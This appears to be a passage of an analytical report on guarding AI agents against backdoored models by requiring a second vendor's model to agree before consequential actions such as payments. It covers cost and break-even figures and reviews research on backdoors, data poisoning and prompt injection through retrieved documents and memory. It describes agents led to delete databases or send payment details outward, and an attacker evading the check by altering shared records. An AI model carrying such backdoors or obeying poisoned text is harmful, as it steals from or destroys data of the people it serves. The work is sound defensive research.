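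McDanel (2025), in *Beyond Trusting Trust*, applies Thompson's compiler problem to models that write code, and proposes comparing whole programs instead of single tokens. Several independently trained models each write a program for the same request. Every model then rates the programs that the others wrote, according to how likely it would have been to write each one itself. For program c, rated by model M:

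L(c, M) = the average, over all the tokens in c, of log P(token | the tokens before it, M)

The score of program cᵢ averages these ratings over the n − 1 models that didn't write it:

score(cᵢ) = −(1 / (n − 1)) × Σ L(cᵢ, Mⱼ), for all j ≠ i

A low score means that the program is likely under the other models, and the system uses the program with the lowest score. If one model inserts malicious code, that code should be unlikely under the others and raise the program's score. Each model can split the finished text into its own tokens, so the method works with models from different vendors, which CleanGen mostly can't do.

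McDanel reports no experiment, but states that the models must have different origins and that the malicious part must be large relative to the program, because the score is an average over tokens. Suppose the other models give ordinary tokens an average log probability of −0.3 and the tokens of a ten-token payload −6. The payload raises the score of a 50-token script from 0.30 to 1.44, but that of a 500-token program only to 0.41. An honest program in an unusual style could easily score 0.5, in which case the system would choose the malicious one.

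With only two models, Model A rates Model B's program and Model B rates Model A's. Once the trigger has appeared, a backdoored Model A may assign the payload such a high probability that it rates the clean program as unlikely. The ranking also selects a program even when every candidate looks suspicious. Scoring the least natural stretch of each program would reduce the dilution, but would penalise harmless quirks more often. Testing how these effects balance would require planting backdoors in code-writing models. Nogueira and colleagues compared code from many models, but they counted accidental faults.

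### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer can create independence by splitting the training data. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divided a fine-tuning dataset into slices, trained one model on each and had the models vote on every token. A poisoned example sits in one slice, so it can corrupt only one voter. This gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes. If the leading token has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, changing k training examples can't alter the result as long as:

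V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

Each corrupted voter can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. If 20 models split 15 to 5, an attacker who changes four examples can't change the outcome.

Ghitu and Wicker calculated how many training examples an attacker would have to change to make a group of voting models choose a particular wrong tool call. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools among 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model. In the median test case, the attacker would have to change 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, which is nearly the maximum possible with 500 voters. By comparison, the 100 poisoned samples that planted Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service backdoor could corrupt at most 100 of the 500 voters.

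The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each copy made the group about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee fell to 163 examples.

The guarantee applies to one prompt at a time, so a strong one for an ordinary invoice doesn't carry over to the same invoice with a trigger on it, where the votes may split differently. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the open problems. All 500 copies also started from the same base model, so a backdoor in that base would reach all of them. Two vendors' models have separate bases, but unlike with the 500 copies, nobody has kept their training data apart.

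Ghitu and Wicker also tried an actual attack. They poisoned 10% of the data used to teach a model people's preferences, so that the model would bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on single models and at most 6% of the time when 20 models voted.

The mathematical guarantee can't explain that result. If Ghitu and Wicker split the data at random, about a tenth of every slice was poisoned, while 20 voters can guarantee protection against only about nine changed examples. Voting may have worked because each model brought up the subject less than half the time, and the models rarely did so at the same point in a sentence. A backdoor that fired 97% of the time in every voter would probably win the vote.

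### From text to agents

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, built a test bed for attacks on agents that answer questions, write code, browse the web and drive a simulated car. They also tested CleanGen's signal there by comparing the agent's token probabilities with a reference model's in clean and attacked runs. The tokens of the attacker's action had slightly higher probabilities than other tokens, but the gap varied between tasks. As a detector, the signal was only modestly better than guessing.

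Feng and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single answers don't carry over directly to agents. In their view, the harm may come several steps after the trigger, and ordinary reasoning, retrieved documents and tool output dilute the signal in the meantime.

Their set-up suggests another explanation, because they put the attacks in the agent's plan, retrieved documents or tool outputs, not in the weights of the commercial models they tested. A reference model that reads the same poisoned text may also give the attacker's action a high probability, which would keep the ratio between the two models' probabilities near 1. Their result is a good reason to doubt that CleanGen stops attacks in an agent's input, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent whose own weights contain the backdoor.

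### Attacks that both models read

An agreement check has the same weakness. If a poisoned note in the company's records leads Model A to try to delete a database, it may well lead Model B to do the same, and the check then allows the deletion even though neither model has a backdoor.

Feng and colleagues found that such attacks transfer well between vendors. In their coding tasks, the attacker wanted the agent to do something destructive, such as delete a database. Three of the attacks placed poisoned text in the documents or memories that the agent retrieves. They succeeded 59% to 98% of the time on five commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Such transfer raises e in the formula for harm, the chance that a clean Model B proposes the payload anyway. If e is 0.8 and the other values are unchanged, adding Model B lowers the chance of harm only from 90% to 72%.

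Feng and colleagues ran each model alone, so nobody knows how often the same attack would have succeeded against two models on the same task. The separate rates do set limits on this. If an attack succeeds against one model on a share *a* of tasks and against the other on a share *b*, it succeeds against both on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them (or none, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. The table applies these limits to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini on the coding tasks.

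| Attack and where it enters | Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | GPT-5-mini alone | Both, at least | Both, if independent | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadChain, in the plan | 1% | 51% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| PoisonedRAG, in retrieved documents | 80% | 59% | 39% | 47% | 59% |
| TrojanRAG, in retrieved documents | 80% | 91% | 71% | 73% | 80% |
| AgentPoison, in memory | 87% | 78% | 65% | 68% | 78% |
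| AdvAgent, in the agent's environment | 27% | 79% | 6% | 22% | 27% |

A second model would almost eliminate the BadChain attack, because Claude resists it. A second model would do little against TrojanRAG, even if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated. AdvAgent could succeed against both models at a rate between 6% and 27%, and only running both on the same tasks would show the actual rate.

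The best partner can also change with the task. In web browsing, BadChain succeeded on 97% of Claude's tasks, 99% of Gemini 3 Flash's and none of GPT-4o-mini's. It would therefore succeed on both Claude and Gemini at least 96% of the time, but never on both Claude and GPT-4o-mini. These figures warrant some caution, because Claude reportedly also completed 98% of the same tasks correctly, which is hard to reconcile with a 97% success rate for an attack meant to make it choose the wrong item.

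An agreement check might do better than these limits suggest, because it compares actions rather than outcomes. Two agents could try to delete the same database with different commands, and the mismatch would stop them both. But that would be luck, and an attacker could prevent the mismatch by writing the exact command into the poisoned note. Reading the important facts from a source the attacker can't edit is a safer defence, and the company can add it without a second model.

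### The experiment that is missing

Several studies come close to testing an agreement check against a backdoored agent. *AgentRAE* (2026) describes phone-operating agents with a backdoor that an on-screen notification can trigger. Two standard repairs left attack success at about 89%, close to its original level. The paper suggests checking the agent's output against a second model and calls the wider problem open. ReAgent, a defence for agents by Li, Liang and colleagues, relies on the suspect agent's own explanation of what it is doing, so it assumes that the backdoor has left the model's ability to analyse its own behaviour intact.

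In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of agents exchanged messages until they settled on a number. A single disruptive agent was enough to make agreement collapse, and larger groups had more trouble agreeing even when every member was honest. The agents used no tools. They also had to negotiate, unlike two models that each send one proposal to ordinary code.

The closest test is Arai's *Simulation Study on the Proposed Multi-Agent Backdoor Detection System* (2026). Three agents planned a task, carried it out and looked up information. Arai deliberately compromised one of them, and an auditor from a different model family checked whether each agent's actions followed from its stated reasoning. The system blocked all five attacks and allowed all five harmless tasks. With so few attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. The system also searched for suspicious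 trigger patterns, and in the main demonstration the trigger was the word "SECRET" in double angle brackets. Arai assumed the auditor was clean, and the auditor judged actions without proposing any of its own.

A direct test would pair Model A, which has a backdoor in its weights, with each of several other models. Each pair would do the same tasks, with and without the trigger, and the harness would carry out a consequential action only when both models proposed it.

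| Model A's partner | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| None | How often the backdoor works when nothing stops it |
| Another copy of Model A | Whether comparing actions helps without any independence |
| A clean model from another developer | How often a clean partner proposes the payload, and how many harmless actions the check blocks |
| A separate fine-tune of Model A's poisoned base | How often an inherited backdoor fires in both models on the same input |
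| A fixed rule, such as paying only accounts on file | What a company could get without a second model |

The test should include the fixed rule because the rule alone might stop the theft in the invoice example. The second model is worth adding only for actions that nobody can write such a rule for.

Most of the parts for this experiment already exist, including Boisvert and colleagues' recipe for the customer-service backdoor. If the trigger were a meaningless reference code, a clean partner would almost certainly not propose sending the customer's payment details to an outside server, so the check would appear to work very well. The test would be more informative with triggers that are themselves instructions, and with an attacker who knows about the check and tries to evade it, for example by having Model A alter a record that both models read later. The main result should be the share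 of triggered tasks in which harm occurs by any route, alongside the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

The test could be fairly small. If none of 300 triggered tasks ended in harm, the true rate of harm would be below 1% at 95% confidence. About 420 triggered tasks per arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 4% rate and a 1% rate. The agents would need to be better at their tasks than Boisvert and colleagues' were, because two weak agents would disagree so often that the number of blocked actions would be little evidence about a stronger pair.

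Even with many more tasks, this experiment couldn't estimate s, the real-world chance that both models have the same backdoor, because the experimenter decides in advance whether Model B is poisoned. Estimating s would take a separate test that feeds the same poisoned documents into several developers' training pipelines.

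## What the second model costs and what it buys

A company pays for a second model whether or not anyone attacks. The vendor charges for inference, meaning the tokens the model reads and writes. The agent also has to wait for a second answer, people have to review harmless actions that the check stops, and someone has to maintain a system that depends on two vendors. Inference is the easiest of these costs to estimate, but often not the largest.

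### Why "double" is only a first estimate

Running two similarly priced models at every step roughly doubles the inference bill. The increase may be smaller if the second model is cheaper or the harness calls it only for consequential actions. But each call can still be expensive, because the second model has to read everything relevant to the decision, and an agent's history can be long.

Vendors charge much less for text that a model has read recently because they can store the processed version, which is called caching. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Storing new text costs $5 per million tokens, and rereading it costs $0.20. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so caching saves most of the input cost. Caching saves little on a model that the harness calls only occasionally, because Anthropic's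 standard stored copy lasts five minutes.

### One run at list prices

Suppose the invoice agent takes 20 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and records. At each step the model writes 1,000 tokens, including its reasoning, and a tool returns 2,000. Over the run the model reads 770,000 tokens, of which 67,000 are new. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Model A, the run costs $0.88. Without caching it would cost $3.48.

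Model B is Gemini 4 Carbon. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the same input, output and rereading prices as for Opus 5.5 from 1 December 2026, with no extra charge for storing text. If Model B works through all 20 steps alongside Model A, it adds $0.81, so the run costs 1.9 times as much as with Model A alone.

The harness could instead call Model B only at steps 10 and 20, when the agent is about to pay an invoice. The harness leaves out Model A's reasoning, so Model B reads 28,000 tokens the first time and 48,000 the second. If nothing is left in the cache, the two calls add $0.34, which is more than two-fifths of the price of calling Model B at every step, for a tenth as many calls.

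The table repeats the calculation for other partners. The GPT-6.2 prices come from Exame's *GPT-6.2 Astra e Sol* (2026), and the GPT-6 Luna prices from OpenAI's September 2026 price list. The figures assume that OpenAI still charges 25% more than the input price to store text, as it did for GPT-6.

| Model B | Input and output price per million tokens | Added cost at every step | Added cost at two decisions |
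|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 and $40 | $1.75 (200%) | $0.69 (79%) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 and $20 | $0.81 (92%) | $0.34 (39%) |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 and $10 | $0.44 (50%) | $0.17 (20%) |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $0.03 (3%) | $0.01 (1%) |

The second model can be cheaper without being much weaker. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability and Carbon scored 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026).

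The length of the agent's history affects the cost more than the choice of model does. An agent that has worked for days might have 500,000 tokens of history, and reading it afresh for a single decision would cost $2 with a model priced like Carbon. The harness could instead send only the invoice, the supplier's record and the purchase order, which would take 3,000 tokens and cut the cost to about three cents. But then Model B can't notice anything wrong in the rest of the history, and ordinary code has to choose the records, since a backdoored Model A could leave out the one that matters. Decisions that can wait a few hours also cost less, because Anthropic halves its token prices for batch processing.

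List prices also don't reflect how many tokens each model uses. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the same input and output prices, yet OpenAI reported that Astra cost about 5% as much per task on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. OpenAI's comparison with a rival may be biased, but even a much smaller gap would matter more than most differences in list price. A company should measure the cost on its own tasks.

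### What systems with several models have measured

In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026), Wu, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answer 100 research questions. A fourth model, Grok 4.6, analysed the three answers and then wrote a combined one. The whole process used 4.4 times as many tokens as Claude alone. Another model judged the results, giving the combined answers 70.98 points on average and Claude's 70.52. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.69 to 1.61, so the extra tokens may not have improved the answers at all.

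Combining the answers used most of those tokens. The three models' own answers took only 1.8 times as many tokens as Claude's, partly because Claude wrote more than the other two together. An agreement check avoids the combining step because ordinary code compares the answers. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) gives a similar breakdown for three small models. Their answers cost about $0.0015 a task, and a majority vote added no cost, while methods that had a model combine the answers added $0.0015 to $0.0020.

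Gains in accuracy from using several models seem to shrink as the models improve. *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) found that groups of models that discussed eye cases were more likely than single models to list all the plausible diagnoses. The groups' odds of doing so were 2.33 times those of single models when the models were open-source, but only 1.37 times (95% interval 1.01 to 1.85) when they were leading commercial ones. A company that already uses a leading model therefore shouldn't count on better answers to justify the cost of a second one, particularly as an agreement check involves no discussion between the models.

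No published study appears to measure how often two vendors' models propose different values for the same payment, which is the number a company most needs. Chainlink's near-total agreement on corporate announcements is encouraging, but Yagubyan's reruns of single models suggest that loosely specified office tasks would produce many mismatches. The calculations below assume a 3% mismatch rate. Two models would disagree about that often if each got 2% of decisions wrong, their errors overlapped as assumed earlier for the test on past decisions, and their correct proposals always matched.

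### Delay and upkeep

If the harness calls both models at every step, it can call them at the same time and wait for the slower one. If it calls Model B only for consequential actions, it must first wait for Model A's proposal to know whether the action is consequential. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 wrote about 69 tokens a second, so a 1,000-token reply would take about 15 seconds. Two such waits would lengthen the 20-step run by about a tenth. Checking every token with CleanGen made generation about 30% slower. Neither delay matters much for invoices, but a false block can hold up a payment for much longer, so the cost of a review should include any resulting late fee.

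Running two models means managing two contracts, two sets of prompts and two upgrade schedules. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after about eleven weeks, and Google's price for Carbon doubles after its promotion ends on 30 November 2026. Each new model version needs another test on the company's past decisions. Running 200 past decisions five times each would cost about $170 at Carbon's prices, while having a person review the 200 results at $4 each would cost $800. Most of the upkeep cost would be engineers' time spent on prompts, field rules and faults in the harness.

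At $80 an hour, an engineer who spent 250 hours a year on this would cost $20,000. That is $0.20 per action over 100,000 consequential actions a year, about the same as the inference cost, and $20 per action over 1,000.

### When the second model pays

Leaving upkeep aside for a moment, let p be the chance that a backdoor in Model A produces a harmful action on any one decision, and L the loss if it does. Without a second model, the company loses p × L per action on average. A second model that prevents a share v of the harm reduces this to p × L × (1 − v), but costs c in inference and causes a review, costing r, on a share d of harmless actions. It pays if:

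p × L × v > c + d × r

Dividing both sides by L × v gives the break-even chance:

p = (c + d × r) / (L × v)

In this example, inference for the second model costs $0.20 per action, slightly more than Carbon's $0.17 per decision, and the two models disagree on 3% of actions. Reviewing a disagreement takes a person six minutes, which costs $4 at $40 an hour, or an average of $0.12 per action. The total cost is therefore $0.32 per action. The loss is $50,000, and the second model prevents 95% of the harm, or $47,500, as it did with the first set of values in the formula for harm given a trigger. Dividing $0.32 by $47,500 gives a break-even chance of a trigger of about 1 in 148,000 per action.

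The next table changes one value at a time.

| Input | Lower value | Pays above a chance of | Higher value | Pays above a chance of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference per action | $0.02 | 1 in 339,000 | $2 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Disagreement rate | 0.5% | 1 in 216,000 | 30% | 1 in 34,000 |
| Cost of a review | $1 | 1 in 207,000 | $40 | 1 in 34,000 |
| Loss | $500 | 1 in 1,500 | $5 million | 1 in 14.8 million |
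| Share prevented | 20% | 1 in 31,000 | 99% | 1 in 155,000 |

The size of the loss affects the break-even chance most because it varies most, from a small refund to a deleted production database. In the last row, the share prevented is 20% because the attacks also fool a clean Model B four times in five, as some of Feng and colleagues' poisoned documents might. Raising the share prevented from 95% to 99% barely changes the break-even chance, even though it removes four-fifths of the remaining harm. A more independent partner is still worth choosing if it costs the same, but it won't make the check worth its cost if it wasn't already.

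Review costs more than inference once the disagreement rate d exceeds c / r, which is 5% in this example. The threshold is about 2% with GPT-6.2 Sol, at about nine cents a decision, and 0.1% with GPT-6 Luna. With a very cheap second model, most of the cost is therefore the accounts department's review time. Carbon with 3% disagreement costs $0.29 per action in inference and reviews. Luna is cheaper overall only if it disagrees on fewer than about 7% of actions, and a weak model might well disagree more often.

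### How likely the attack would have to be

A 1 in 148,000 chance on every action is a high threshold for a company that doesn't know whether its model has a backdoor. If the company takes 10,000 consequential actions a year, an attacker would put the trigger on one of them, and the backdoor fires 90% of the time, the second model breaks even only if there is at least a 7.5% chance that Model A has a backdoor this attacker can use. A chance that high is hard to believe for a leading vendor's model when nobody has documented such an attack.

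Adding the $20,000 of upkeep raises the required chance to 54%, and a company that believed the chance was that high should stop using Model A. The upkeep alone costs as much as one $50,000 theft about every two and a half years.

An attacker whose first theft worked would probably try again. If ten thefts happened before anyone noticed, the chance required to justify the check would fall from 7.5% to 0.75%, ignoring upkeep. If a single action could cost $5 million, the required chance would fall below 0.1%. The check is therefore easier to justify for an agent that can wipe a company's backups than for one that pays ordinary invoices, unless the company pays very many of them.

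Catching ordinary mistakes can also help to pay for the second model. With the error rates behind the 3% figure, the check would stop 164 of Model A's mistakes in every 10,000 decisions. If an average mistake costs $20 to fix, that saves $0.33 per action, enough to cover inference and reviews even if there is no backdoor. This assumes that the reviewer recognises which proposal is correct and that the company would otherwise have had to pay for these mistakes.

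### Other ways to spend the money

The same money could instead pay for a better model, a second run of Model A, or people. The table compares these options only on protection against a backdoor in Model A, assuming a $50,000 loss and no upkeep costs.

| How the company spends the money | Cost per consequential action | Share of harm prevented | Pays above a chance of |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model from another vendor | $0.32 | 95% | 1 in 148,000 |
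| Model A run again | $0.15 | 10% | 1 in 33,000 |
| A stronger single model | $0.37 | 0% | Never |
| A person checks every action | $4.00 | 95% | 1 in 12,000 |

Replacing Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.2 for the whole run would add $0.74, more than twice the cost of calling Carbon at two decisions. The company would probably get better work, but it would still be relying on one model. A stronger model isn't less likely to have a backdoor, and in Hubinger and colleagues' experiments, backdoors were more persistent in the larger models.

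A second run of Model A costs only about three cents a decision because it can reread the history already in the cache. The $0.15 also includes reviews, again assuming 3% disagreement. If the backdoor fires 90% of the time, independently on each run, both runs propose the payload on 81% of triggered inputs, so the rerun prevents only a tenth of the harm. If it fires 20% of the time, both runs propose the payload on only 4% of triggered inputs, and the rerun prevents 80% of the harm. If the backdoor fires on the same inputs every time, the rerun prevents nothing.

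Having a person check every action protects against things that a second model can't, such as a backdoor that both models share. The 95% catch rate is a guess, and someone who has approved thousands of correct payments may stop reading them closely. If people caught only half of the attacks, checking every action would be worth the cost only if the chance were above about 1 in 6,000.

The choice between human review and a second model depends more on the number of consequential actions than on any of these other factors. Having people check every action costs $4 an action and needs little upkeep. The second model costs $0.32 an action plus, in this example, $20,000 a year, so it is cheaper only above about 5,400 actions a year. A small firm that pays 50 invoices a week, or about 2,600 a year, is better off having someone check each one.

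At any volume, the company should start with fixed rules, such as paying only accounts on file, because they cost almost nothing. It should then recalculate the break-even point, counting only the harm the rules don't prevent.
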